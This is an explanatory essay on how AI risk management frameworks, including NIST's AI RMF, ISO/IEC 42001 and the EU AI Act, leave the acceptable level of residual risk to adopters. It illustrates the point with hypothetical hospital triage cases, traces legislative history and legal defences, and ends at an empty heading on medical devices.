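# Why AI risk frameworks leave the level of acceptable risk to those who adopt them

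## Acceptable risk and where a framework needs it

AI risk management frameworks set out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems may cause. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all write them. Among the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. Most of the main frameworks require the organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they rarely state how much risk that is. The adopter, meaning the organisation that applies the framework to AI it develops, sells or uses, must then set the level itself. This arrangement is called deferral.

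### Two hospitals, one model

In a hypothetical case, two hospitals are considering the same AI model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. With every safeguard in place, the model still misses 2 of every 1,000 urgent patients and sends them to wait. Hospital A allows up to 5 misses in 1,000, while Hospital B allows only 1. Hospital A therefore uses the model and Hospital B does not, even though both correctly followed the same procedure, which left the limit for them to set.

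The procedure is the standard one in ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline *Risk management* (2018). Staff first identify what could go wrong. The model might rate a heart attack as indigestion, or it might fill the urgent queue with people who could have waited.

Next they estimate how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. Published rates are higher than the hospitals' 2 in 1,000, and they vary widely. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates of under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than it is) from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another. The reviewers suggest that the 2% may reflect a stricter definition, limited to errors that could cause harm, so some of the variation may come from how researchers defined under-triage.

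Then the hospitals reduce the risk. For example, a nurse rechecks everyone with chest pain, and abnormal vital signs override the model's rating. The risk that remains, here the 2 in 1,000, is called the residual risk, and each hospital compares it with its own limit. ISO describes this part as a loop in which an organization treats the risk, checks whether the treatment worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if it is not. Hospital A accepts the remaining risk, but Hospital B does not and has to treat it again.

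Identifying, estimating and reducing risk does not produce A's limit of 5 or B's limit of 1. The rule is to go ahead if *r* ≤ *L*, where *r* is the residual risk and *L* is the limit. Testing gives an estimate of *r*, and more testing improves it, but *L* has to come from somebody's decision about how many missed patients the benefits of the model are worth. The rule can't be applied until somebody makes that decision. In a hospital that sees 20,000 urgent patients a year, *r* means 40 missed patients, while A's limit would permit 100 and B's would permit 20.

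B's stricter limit does not make it the more careful hospital, because strict limits also harm patients. Emergency doctors have argued for years over how many heart patients they may wrongly send home. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) points out that a very low limit leads to needless admissions, and with them hospital infections, falls, false positive tests and unnecessary procedures. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, cites two different figures. Emergency physicians in a survey would tolerate fewer than 1% missed cardiac events, while a separate analysis put the acceptable rate of missed diagnoses at 2%, because further testing also injures people. The figures don't contradict each other,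 because the survey recorded what doctors feel able to live with and the analysis weighed one harm against another. The plan sets the trial's own margin at 1.5%, based on clinical judgement and the literature.

A numerical limit also needs a rule for deciding whether test results meet it. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, the researchers set two limits before testing an AI symptom checker: at most 5% of urgent cases missed, and at most 30% of less urgent cases rated too high. The two limits reflect a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The researchers also required the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, to lie below the limit. The system did not meet the limit for urgent cases, because it missed 28 of 406, or 6.9%, with an interval from 4.6% to 9.8%.

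The same requirement could reverse Hospital A's decision. If the hospital's estimate of 2 in 1,000 comes from 2 misses among 1,000 test patients, the interval extends to about 7 in 1,000, above A's limit of 5. If it comes from 20 misses among 10,000 patients, the interval ends near 3 in 1,000 and A can go ahead. Whoever sets the acceptable level therefore also has to decide how much evidence is needed to show that the risk is within it.

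### What the terms mean

The standards define risk in two ways. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write safety standards, also called Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The hospitals' 2 in 1,000 is only the probability. Even at the same rate, a three-hour wait is a much greater risk for patients with a stroke than for patients with a broken wrist. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones and starts from what the organisation wants to achieve. Under that definition, a lawsuit over a missed patient is a risk to the hospital in its own right.

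The other terms come from ISO's risk vocabulary. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces the current version, ISO 31073, word for word. ISO 31073 replaced ISO's *Risk management* (2009), known as Guide 73, which many AI documents still cite although ISO withdrew it in November 2023.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. ISO notes that it can include risk nobody has identified, which the hospitals can't include in the comparison because they haven't estimated it. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk to achieve its objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, has nearly the same definition and prescribes no level. Risk criteria are the written rules against which the organisation compares an assessed risk. They turn tolerance, which is a disposition, into something staff can apply. Hospital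 B's board may be nervous about missed patients, but staff need a rule such as "no more than 1 urgent patient in 1,000, measured over six months".

That sentence is close to a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify the severity. AI companies more often use a capability threshold, which requires safeguards once a model can do a specified thing. For instance, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen needs stronger protection before release. This kind of limit doesn't include an estimate of how likely an attack is. Some developers also count only marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose.

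### Acceptable, tolerable and low

Acceptable risk is a level of risk at which the person or body entitled to decide allows an activity to go ahead. In ordinary speech, people don't clearly distinguish this phrase from two others.

In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), written for the general public, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguished tolerable from acceptable risk. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Under this approach, regulators refuse some risks outright and leave others alone because they are small enough. Risks in between must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which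 is judged by weighing the cost of each further reduction against what it achieves.

If 2 misses in 1,000 is acceptable in HSE's sense, Hospital A doesn't have to reduce the risk further. If it is only tolerable, A may run the model but has to keep looking for ways to reduce the misses. When a cheap second check would bring them down to 1.5 in 1,000, A should adopt it even though 2 was already under the limit. A simple pass mark creates no such duty. In both cases the risk is acceptable in the broad sense that A may proceed. Unlike HSE, ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms.

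Sorting AI systems into high and low risk does not settle which risks are acceptable, because "low" describes only the size of a risk. HSE put the yearly chance of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100, and from lightning at 1 in 10 million. Climbers accept their risk willingly, but people demand that risks imposed by others be very low compared with the ones they choose. A risk far smaller than the climber's may therefore still be unacceptable when a factory imposes it on its neighbours.

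### Three forms of deferral

Frameworks can leave the level to the adopter in different ways, and the differences affect what an outsider can check.

In silent deferral, the barest form, the framework requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable but gives neither a level nor a way to set one. If the hospitals' manual consisted only of the loop described above, each hospital could decide again what risk was acceptable whenever a new result came in. Nobody outside could tell afterwards which limit, if any, had applied.

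Explicit deferral obliges the adopter to write criteria, so an inspector can hold Hospital B to its figure of 1 in 1,000. ISO 31000 and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) both defer in this way. ISO 31000 advises the organisation to specify the amount and type of risk it may or may not take. *AI Risk Management* is a draft standard that the European standards bodies circulated for comment in May 2026 in support of the EU's AI Act. It obliges providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

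That is better than silence, but the gain is limited because ISO advises organisations to set their criteria at the start and also to keep reviewing and amending them. Hospital B could therefore look at its result, raise its limit to 2 and approve the model. An inspector would need the date and reasons for the change to see what had happened. According to *Risk assessment process*, a textbook chapter, boards and directors are sometimes unwilling to define criteria at all because they fear that people will later hold the stated level of harm against them.

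Under bounded deferral, the adopter writes the criteria within outer limits set by someone else. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) shows what an outer limit looks like. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule out an activity that causes them unless its operators can reduce the risk. It proposed numerical criteria for only a few categories, such as risks of death. HSE wrote these limits for its own decisions as a regulator and still relies on them, but it states that they are not guidance for the businesses it oversees, so they are more a model for limits on adopters than an example of them.

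How much a bound achieves depends on how strict it is. Suppose a health ministry capped misses at 4 in 1,000. Hospital A would have to lower its limit from 5, but it could still accept the model, which misses 2 in 1,000, and Hospital B would still reject it. The hospitals would reach the same decision only if the cap were below 2, and then both would have to reject the model as it stands.

In principle, a standard's drafters can also avoid leaving the level of acceptable risk to its users. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the drafting committee is meant to determine whether it or the standard's users will carry out the risk assessment. When the committee assesses the risk from a known hazard in a particular product, it can build the tolerable level into the requirements, which gives the manufacturer a specification to meet.

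### The adopter and the people exposed

Each hospital sets the limit on a risk that its patients bear. A patient at Hospital A is exposed to a risk that Hospital B has refused to accept for its own patients, and will probably never learn either hospital's limit. NIST makes the general point that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

The standards differ on whose values should set the level of acceptable risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation's criteria should reflect its own values, objectives and resources. The organisation must also consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders. Stakeholders include anyone the decision affects, so the people exposed to the risk may be heard, but they do not decide. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on "the current values of society". HSE went furthest, holding that the final judgement belongs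 to the people who have to bear the risk, with the best technical advice available to them. The CEN-CENELEC draft combines these approaches. The provider writes the criteria, even though the draft concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face.

Leaving the level of acceptable risk to adopters raises two questions. The first is whether there are good reasons to do so when much of the risk falls on other people. The second is what happens when many adopters, each with its own limit, expose the same public to their AI systems.

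## Risk tolerance in the NIST framework and risk criteria in ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, both let the organisations that adopt them decide what level of risk is acceptable. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply either. The NIST framework is guidance that an organisation can follow in whole or in part, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an outside auditor can check.

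### NIST's passage on tolerance

NIST deals with the level of acceptable risk in three paragraphs. It states at the start of the first that the framework can help to prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A company can therefore use the framework to decide that a faulty hiring tool needs attention before a clumsy chatbot, but has to look elsewhere to learn how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

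NIST writes that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use, and that tolerances are likely to change as systems, policies and norms change. It adds that tolerances differ between organisations because their priorities and resources differ. Context is a good reason for different limits, because a wrong answer does more damage in a pharmacy than in a film-recommendation service. Resources are a weaker reason, because two pharmacies that give the same advice to similar customers expose them to the same harm, even if one has less money for safeguards. NIST does not discuss whether resources should affect tolerance.

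In the second paragraph NIST concedes that people are still debating how to weigh harms against costs and benefits. Until they resolve this, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". NIST doesn't say what an organisation should do in that case. A cautious one would wait, because it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Another might decide that the framework doesn't cover its case and release the system anyway. This lack of guidance matters most for new kinds of AI system, where there may be no established risk limit to adopt.

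In the third paragraph, NIST says that organisations should first follow existing rules on risk tolerance, which may come from a regulator, a sector or a profession. Its list also includes "organizational" requirements, so a company's own earlier policy can count. Where no guidelines exist, organisations should "define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST writes that they can then use the framework to manage their risks, so the framework applies only after someone has set the limit.

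Existing rules don't necessarily set a level of acceptable risk. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework includes illustrative risk tiers and controls (OCC, 2026). Tiers can help a bank decide how closely to monitor a system that approves loans, but they aren't enough for it to decide how many wrong refusals to accept.

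That leaves "reasonable" as the only limit on the adopter's choice, and NIST gives no test for it. Negligence law uses a similar standard, which works because a judge or jury decides, after an injury, whether someone took the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under the NIST framework, the organisation that sets a tolerance also decides whether it is reasonable, unless a court takes up the matter later.

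### Tolerance in the four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what adopters should achieve, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and the possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers decisions and responses.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on pavements. Under Map, it sets and documents a risk tolerance of one injured pedestrian per 100,000 deliveries. Under Measure, it has to demonstrate that the robots are safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Trials suggest 0.6 injuries per 100,000 deliveries. Under Manage, it decides whether to proceed, and it does. The same robots would have failed if the company had set its tolerance at 0.5.

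The tolerance also affects how thoroughly the company looks for risks. Under Govern, an organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its tolerance. Under Measure, it consults outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates more injuries can therefore justify fewer checks and fewer conversations with pedestrians, which can make its estimate of the risk less reliable.

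NIST expects an organisation to know enough after Map to make an initial "go/no-go decision", before the tests under Measure. The organisation revisits this decision under Manage. The Core makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk.

NIST's approach is explicit deferral because it asks organisations to document their risk tolerance, but it can become silent deferral in practice. NIST allows organisations to select among the Core's items, so a company can skip the one on documenting tolerance and still describe itself as a user of the framework. Even a company that follows every item does not have to publish its tolerance. NIST does expect documentation of the residual risk to inform end users about possible harm. A pedestrian might therefore learn how often the robots injure people without learning what injury rate the company would accept.

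The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests actions for each function. NIST describes it as voluntary, like the framework itself, and invites users to pick the suggestions that suit their needs and interests.

### When development should stop

NIST comes closest to setting a limit of its own when it says that development and deployment of a system with "unacceptable negative risk levels" should stop safely until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

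Severe harm that is already occurring is the easiest for an outsider to check, because there are injured people or emptied bank accounts to point to. It is much harder to establish that a catastrophic risk is present. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, but it doesn't state how probable a catastrophe must be before the sentence applies. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that their new model will help somebody cause mass deaths. One concludes that a catastrophic risk is present and stops. The other considers the chance too small and releases the model. Both can claim to have followed NIST's sentence, because each had to choose its own threshold.

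The NIST framework leaves the organisation to judge when to stop. Just before the sentence on stopping, it refers to risks "which the organization determines to be highest", and it gives nobody outside the organisation the power to order a stop.

NIST changed the sentence during drafting. The August 2022 draft applied to systems that present "the highest risk", as quoted in *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a letter to NIST from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. The final text refers to unacceptable risk instead. This was an improvement in one respect, because the highest risk an organisation faces may still be small. But it also made the sentence nearly circular, because it now amounts to saying that an organisation should stop when the risk is one it should not accept.

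The draft would also have kept a system stopped until the organisation could sufficiently mitigate the risks, but the final text requires only that it be able to "manage" them. The Core lists transferring and accepting a risk among the possible responses, so on a literal reading an organisation could end the pause by accepting the risk. NIST can hardly have intended that for catastrophic risks. The sentence still has some use, because a developer that carried on after describing a catastrophic risk in its own files would find it hard to argue that it had followed the framework.

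### The mandate and the ACLU's objection

NIST could not have imposed a level of acceptable risk. It is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, with no power to inspect or fine AI companies, and Congress directed it to produce a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It might also lack the authority to choose a level of risk on the public's behalf. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency worked by consensus, through a public request for information, several drafts and multiple workshops. Hospitals, banks and chatbot makers were unlikely to agree on a single limit that way.

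In a September 2022 letter, the ACLU identified the voluntary approach as the problem. It said it was unrealistic to expect companies to decide, through voluntary adherence, whether to seek profit from a tool they had already invested in. It argued that without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, the incentives would continue to favour profit and leave other people to bear the harm.

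The ACLU also objected to NIST's references to the risk acceptable to "society", as if society had a single tolerance. It argued that societies consist of groups with competing needs, and that NIST had neglected who holds power over a tool and who bears the added risk. One of its examples was software that predicts who will need abortion care, which may pose little risk in one place but a serious risk where the law forbids abortion. The ACLU asked how anyone would decide which systems were "highest" and "lowest" risk when the risk varies in this way.

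NIST's draft framework gave affected communities a "consultative" role, but the ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers. In the final Core, organisations collect feedback from outsiders and set up ways for people to report problems and appeal outcomes, which lets communities influence an organisation's risk tolerance but not set it.

The ACLU suggested that each organisation publicly list the conditions under which it would withdraw a system, and its plan for doing so. Each organisation would still choose its own limits, but outsiders could hold it to them. The ACLU also wanted NIST to present withdrawal as a routine outcome, since a system may be unworkable, too expensive or slightly more harmful than a simpler alternative. It cited Amazon, which had scrapped a recruiting program that was biased against women. The final Core includes procedures for decommissioning systems and mentions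 non-AI alternatives, but it doesn't require organisations to publish their conditions for withdrawal.

In its argument about profit, the ACLU predicted companies' behavior from their incentives and offered no data on how they behave under voluntary frameworks. The argument is also more an objection to relying on a voluntary framework alone than to writing one. NIST could not have created the regulator that the ACLU thought necessary.

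### The revision ordered in 2025

In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to revise the framework. According to a notice now attached to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the revision is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had not published the new text by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains current.

The passage on tolerance mentions none of these subjects, so the ordered deletions would not change it. They are more likely to affect Govern, which includes a category on workforce diversity and a recommendation that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. If NIST removes that category, adopters will still set their own tolerances, but with less advice on whom to involve.

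In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile supplements the framework by applying it to one sector or technology, and this one will direct infrastructure operators towards specific practices. The framework's name may also change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, legal definitions stay unchanged for now. The day after the order, the AI Risk Management Framework still had its old title on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

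### Following a framework as a legal defence

A voluntary framework gains legal weight when a statute gives a defence to those who follow it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes a defence under the law for companies that substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in 2024, or with another recognised AI risk management framework, for which ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious candidate.

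Another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reads the defence more narrowly in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. It says the company must have discovered the violation, for example through testing, feedback or a risk review, and can rely on the review only if it complied with a framework. The statutory words that DLA Piper quotes fit this reading better. The clause on NIST ends with "an internal review process", which makes little sense unless it names a way of discovering a violation. If so, a company that followed NIST but learned of its violation only when the attorney general sued might have no defence.

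On either reading, the defendant partly wrote the standard that protects it. Suppose the attorney general sues over a chatbot that encouraged some users to harm themselves. The company had documented a tolerance of 10 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations about self-harm, measured 8, and released the chatbot. It can show that it compared the risk with its tolerance, as NIST recommends, and this defence could protect it even if the tolerance was lax. But the state could reply that 10 was never a reasonable tolerance, and a judge might then have to decide the level that NIST left open.

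Because Texas law refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, if NIST revises the profile, the revised text becomes the standard in Texas without a vote by Texas legislators.

Colorado once gave the NIST framework a larger role but has now withdrawn that role. The state's 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. They could show that they had done so through a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. LawFuel lists ISO 42001 as an alternative basis for the programme.

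Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk management programme and the affirmative defences, which a defendant has to prove. The new law leaves algorithmic discrimination to existing anti-discrimination law. It thus removes both the obligation to run a risk management programme and the legal credit for running one. It also removes the duty under which a court could have examined whether a company's risk tolerance was too high.

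### Who writes the criteria under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition.

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". Like the NIST framework, the standard explicitly leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation, but it does not include NIST's advice that the level should be reasonable. The organisation's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so legal limits still apply where they exist.

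A note to the clause refers readers to two documents for help in deciding how much risk to take. ISO/IEC 38507 covers the role of governing bodies such as boards, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, based on the general process in ISO 31000. Neither adds a requirement to ISO/IEC 42001, so an organisation could set its criteria without adopting any level of risk from them. Under another note, the organisation may use Guide 51's narrower definition of risk instead of the broad one.

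Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation assesses its risks and compares them with the risk criteria. It must use a method that can produce consistent and comparable results when repeated. The assessment starts with risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives, but it must also cover the consequences for individuals and societies.

Under clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, the organisation chooses its safeguards, checks them against a reference list in the standard's Annex A, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it has included or left out each one. Then "designated management", who work for the organisation that wants to use the system, must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

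ISO/IEC 42001 addresses harm to people outside the organisation mainly through the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4. The organisation has to determine what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and consider the results in its risk assessment. A hospital, for example, can't limit its analysis to lawsuits and lost income. The guidance in Annex B mentions effects on people's legal position, wellbeing and human rights, and the particular needs of children, elderly people and workers.

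Outsiders have much less say in the decision. Annex B recommends consulting experts, including users, "where necessary", but a patient sorted by the model may not be its user. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine which outside parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. The organisation may share the impact assessment with them if it considers this appropriate. A hospital could meet all these requirements without asking any patient how many missed cases would be acceptable.

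Under clauses 8.2 to 8.4, the organisation carries out its plans. It assesses risks and impacts at planned intervals and around significant changes. It applies its safeguards, verifies that they work and revises the ones that don't. It keeps records of all the results.

### What a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, which check whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the organisation's own, and whether the organisation has put it into effect. For certification, an independent body audits the system against the standard. Its auditors can ask for the written risk criteria, the assessments, the managers' approval and evidence that the safeguards work. They can object if the criteria conflict with the organisation's AI policy or if staff ignore the criteria, but no clause lets them object merely because the criteria allow too much risk.

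Both hospitals from the earlier example could therefore obtain a certificate:

| Clause | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1, criteria | Accepts up to 5 missed urgent patients in 1,000 | Accepts up to 1 in 1,000 |
| 6.1.2, assessment | Estimates 2 in 1,000, within its limit | Estimates 2 in 1,000, above its limit |
| 6.1.3, treatment | Managers accept the remaining risk | Managers reject the model as it stands |
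| 6.1.4, impact assessment | Describes the harm to patients who wait too long | Describes the same harm |
| 8.2 to 8.4, operation | Repeats the assessments while the model is in use | Assesses the model again if the supplier improves it |
| Result | Conforms | Conforms |

Suppose Hospital B uses the model anyway. Its patients face the same risk as Hospital A's, but an auditor would find a nonconformity only at B, because B broke its own rule. B could correct this by withdrawing the model or by relaxing its limit. Annex B mentions reconsidering the performance requirements when a system can't meet its documented criteria.

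A certificate is thus evidence that a hospital has risk criteria, applies them and can identify who accepted the remaining risk. Investigators would value the hospital's records of these decisions after an accident. The certificate does not show how many patients the model misses, so an insurer that treated the two certificates as equivalent would overlook a fivefold difference between the limits. The insurer should also check what the certificate covers, because each organisation sets the scope of its own management system.

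### The common template

ISO's management system standards share a template, with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions, so an organisation that already runs a certified system for quality or security can add AI to the same audits and reviews. The template works for organisations of every kind because it covers how they manage their activities, while they choose what results to aim for. ISO 9001, the quality standard, for example, doesn't specify how good a product must be.

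ISO/IEC 42001 most resembles ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Under both standards, an organisation sets its own criteria for accepting risk, compares its safeguards with an annex, writes a statement of applicability and has designated people accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has to cover any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature". The same clauses apply to a bakery with an ordering chatbot and to a maker of self-driving cars, and no single limit on harm would make sense for both.

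Moving from security to AI also changes who bears the loss. A company that accepts a security risk often suffers much of the damage itself, through stolen designs or halted production, although its customers suffer too when their data leak. When a hospital uses AI for triage, the patients the system misses suffer most of the damage. ISO/IEC 42001 takes account of such people mainly through its impact assessment, which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The hospital carries out that assessment itself, and its managers then decide whether to accept the risk.

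## Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, is binding law. Its legislators settled some questions of acceptable risk themselves by banning certain uses of AI and listing others as high-risk. For high-risk systems, somebody must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not set an acceptable level.

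### What the legislators decided

Article 5 bans practices that the legislators considered intolerable. According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article from the London School of Economics, the main ones include manipulating people through subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by governments, and collecting facial images indiscriminately to build databases. Police may not use live biometric identification in public places, except in narrow cases such as a terrorist threat or the search for a missing person. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in May 2026, added prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

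These bans depend on what a system is for or how it works, not on its error rate. A government can't defend a social scoring system by showing that it rarely makes mistakes, and a system for sorting emergency patients isn't a banned practice, however many patients it misses. Teichmann compares the bans to the region of intolerable risk in British safety regulation, but HSE defined that region by the size of the risk, while the Act defines its bans by the kind of use.

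A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine, or because it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III. These include grading exams, sifting job applications, scoring credit, deciding who gets welfare and assisting judges. They also include emergency patient triage, so the model that the two hospitals considered would be high-risk in the EU. Most other systems face only transparency duties or none, while general-purpose models have their own rules and a code of practice.

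When the legislators put a use on the high-risk list, they decided that it could be lawful with proper controls. That decision covers the whole category, so it doesn't settle whether a particular triage model that misses 2 urgent patients in 1,000 is safe enough to sell.

### A judgement without a named judge

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The steps resemble those of ISO 31000, and the provider revisits them when new information emerges after sale.

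Paragraph 5 sets the test for when risk reduction can stop. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as amended to July 2026, requires measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The test applies both to the risk from each hazard and to the system as a whole, and a system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a triage model might miss heart attacks, strokes, severe infections and head injuries, each at a rate of 1 per 1,000 urgent patients. All four would pass if the limit for each hazard were 1.5 per 1,000, but their combined rate of 4 per 1,000 would exceed an overall limit of 3 per 1,000.

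The paragraph doesn't name who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Other parts of the Act point to the provider, the party that places the system on the market. Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 9(9) refers to providers "implementing the risk management system". The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC explicitly assigns the judgment to the provider.

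This moves the first decision away from the hospital. A triage company that accepts 5 misses in 1,000 can offer the same model to every hospital in the EU. Hospital B can still refuse to buy it. If it uses the model, it has to monitor it as a deployer and suspend use if it finds a serious problem. But neither hospital takes part in the judgement that lets the company sell the model.

Outsiders review that judgement before sale only in some cases. For most purposes listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, which a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products) must examine unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. AI in a medical device or other regulated product goes through the product's existing assessment, which often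 also involves a notified body.

Once a high-risk system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can examine it. They can demand the provider's technical documentation, which has to describe its risk management, and they can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Article 82 lets them act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The provider is therefore the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and for most systems no one else does so before people are exposed, but the provider's judgement isn't final.

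Paragraph 5 is less clear about what a reviewer should check. On the narrowest reading, a provider complies by making a judgement and recording it. On a stricter reading, the risk must actually be acceptable, and an authority may disagree with the provider about whether it is. Teichmann thinks the wording implies a reasoned justification, meaning a provider should be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them. The stricter reading makes more sense of the Act, since a duty that any recorded opinion could satisfy would not protect people. But an authority that rejects a provider's level of acceptable risk will have to defend a different one, and the Act gives no figure to rely on.

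Article 9(8) does restrict providers in one useful way, by requiring them to test a high-risk system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A company that sets a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and then measures 2 in 1,000 can't simply raise the threshold for that test. But the Act lets providers choose the thresholds, which need not limit harm. A company could require its model to agree with senior nurses in 95% of cases without deciding how many patients may come to harm in the other 5%.

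### How the wording changed

The wording of the test changed between the European Commission's April 2021 proposal and the final Act of 2024. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the drafts during the negotiations.

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement on residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
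| How far design must reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Outsiders involved in reducing risk | None named | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | None named |

The final text combines the Parliament's limit on risk reduction with a judgement much like the one the Commission had proposed. The negotiators dropped the word "reasonably", which would have given reviewers a clear basis for rejecting a careless or self-serving judgement. They also dropped the reference to stakeholders, which would have given patients, job applicants and others some claim to be heard, but only if somebody considered them relevant.

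They also dropped a sentence that would have required providers to tell users about the residual risks. The final article refers instead to the general information duties in Article 13, which cover a system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. A hospital that buys the triage model should therefore learn how well it performs, but the provider doesn't have to disclose the limit it applied.

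Some references to reasonableness survived. The Parliament wanted providers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks and to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, and both phrases are in the Act. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, proposed limiting the article to risks that can reasonably be mitigated or eliminated through design, development or technical information. That limit is now Article 9(3). Read literally, it excludes a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, even though such a danger may be the best reason not to sell the system. The duty to judge the overall residual risk could still cover such a danger, but the Act leaves unclear how that duty relates to Article 9(3).

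### The lesson from medical devices

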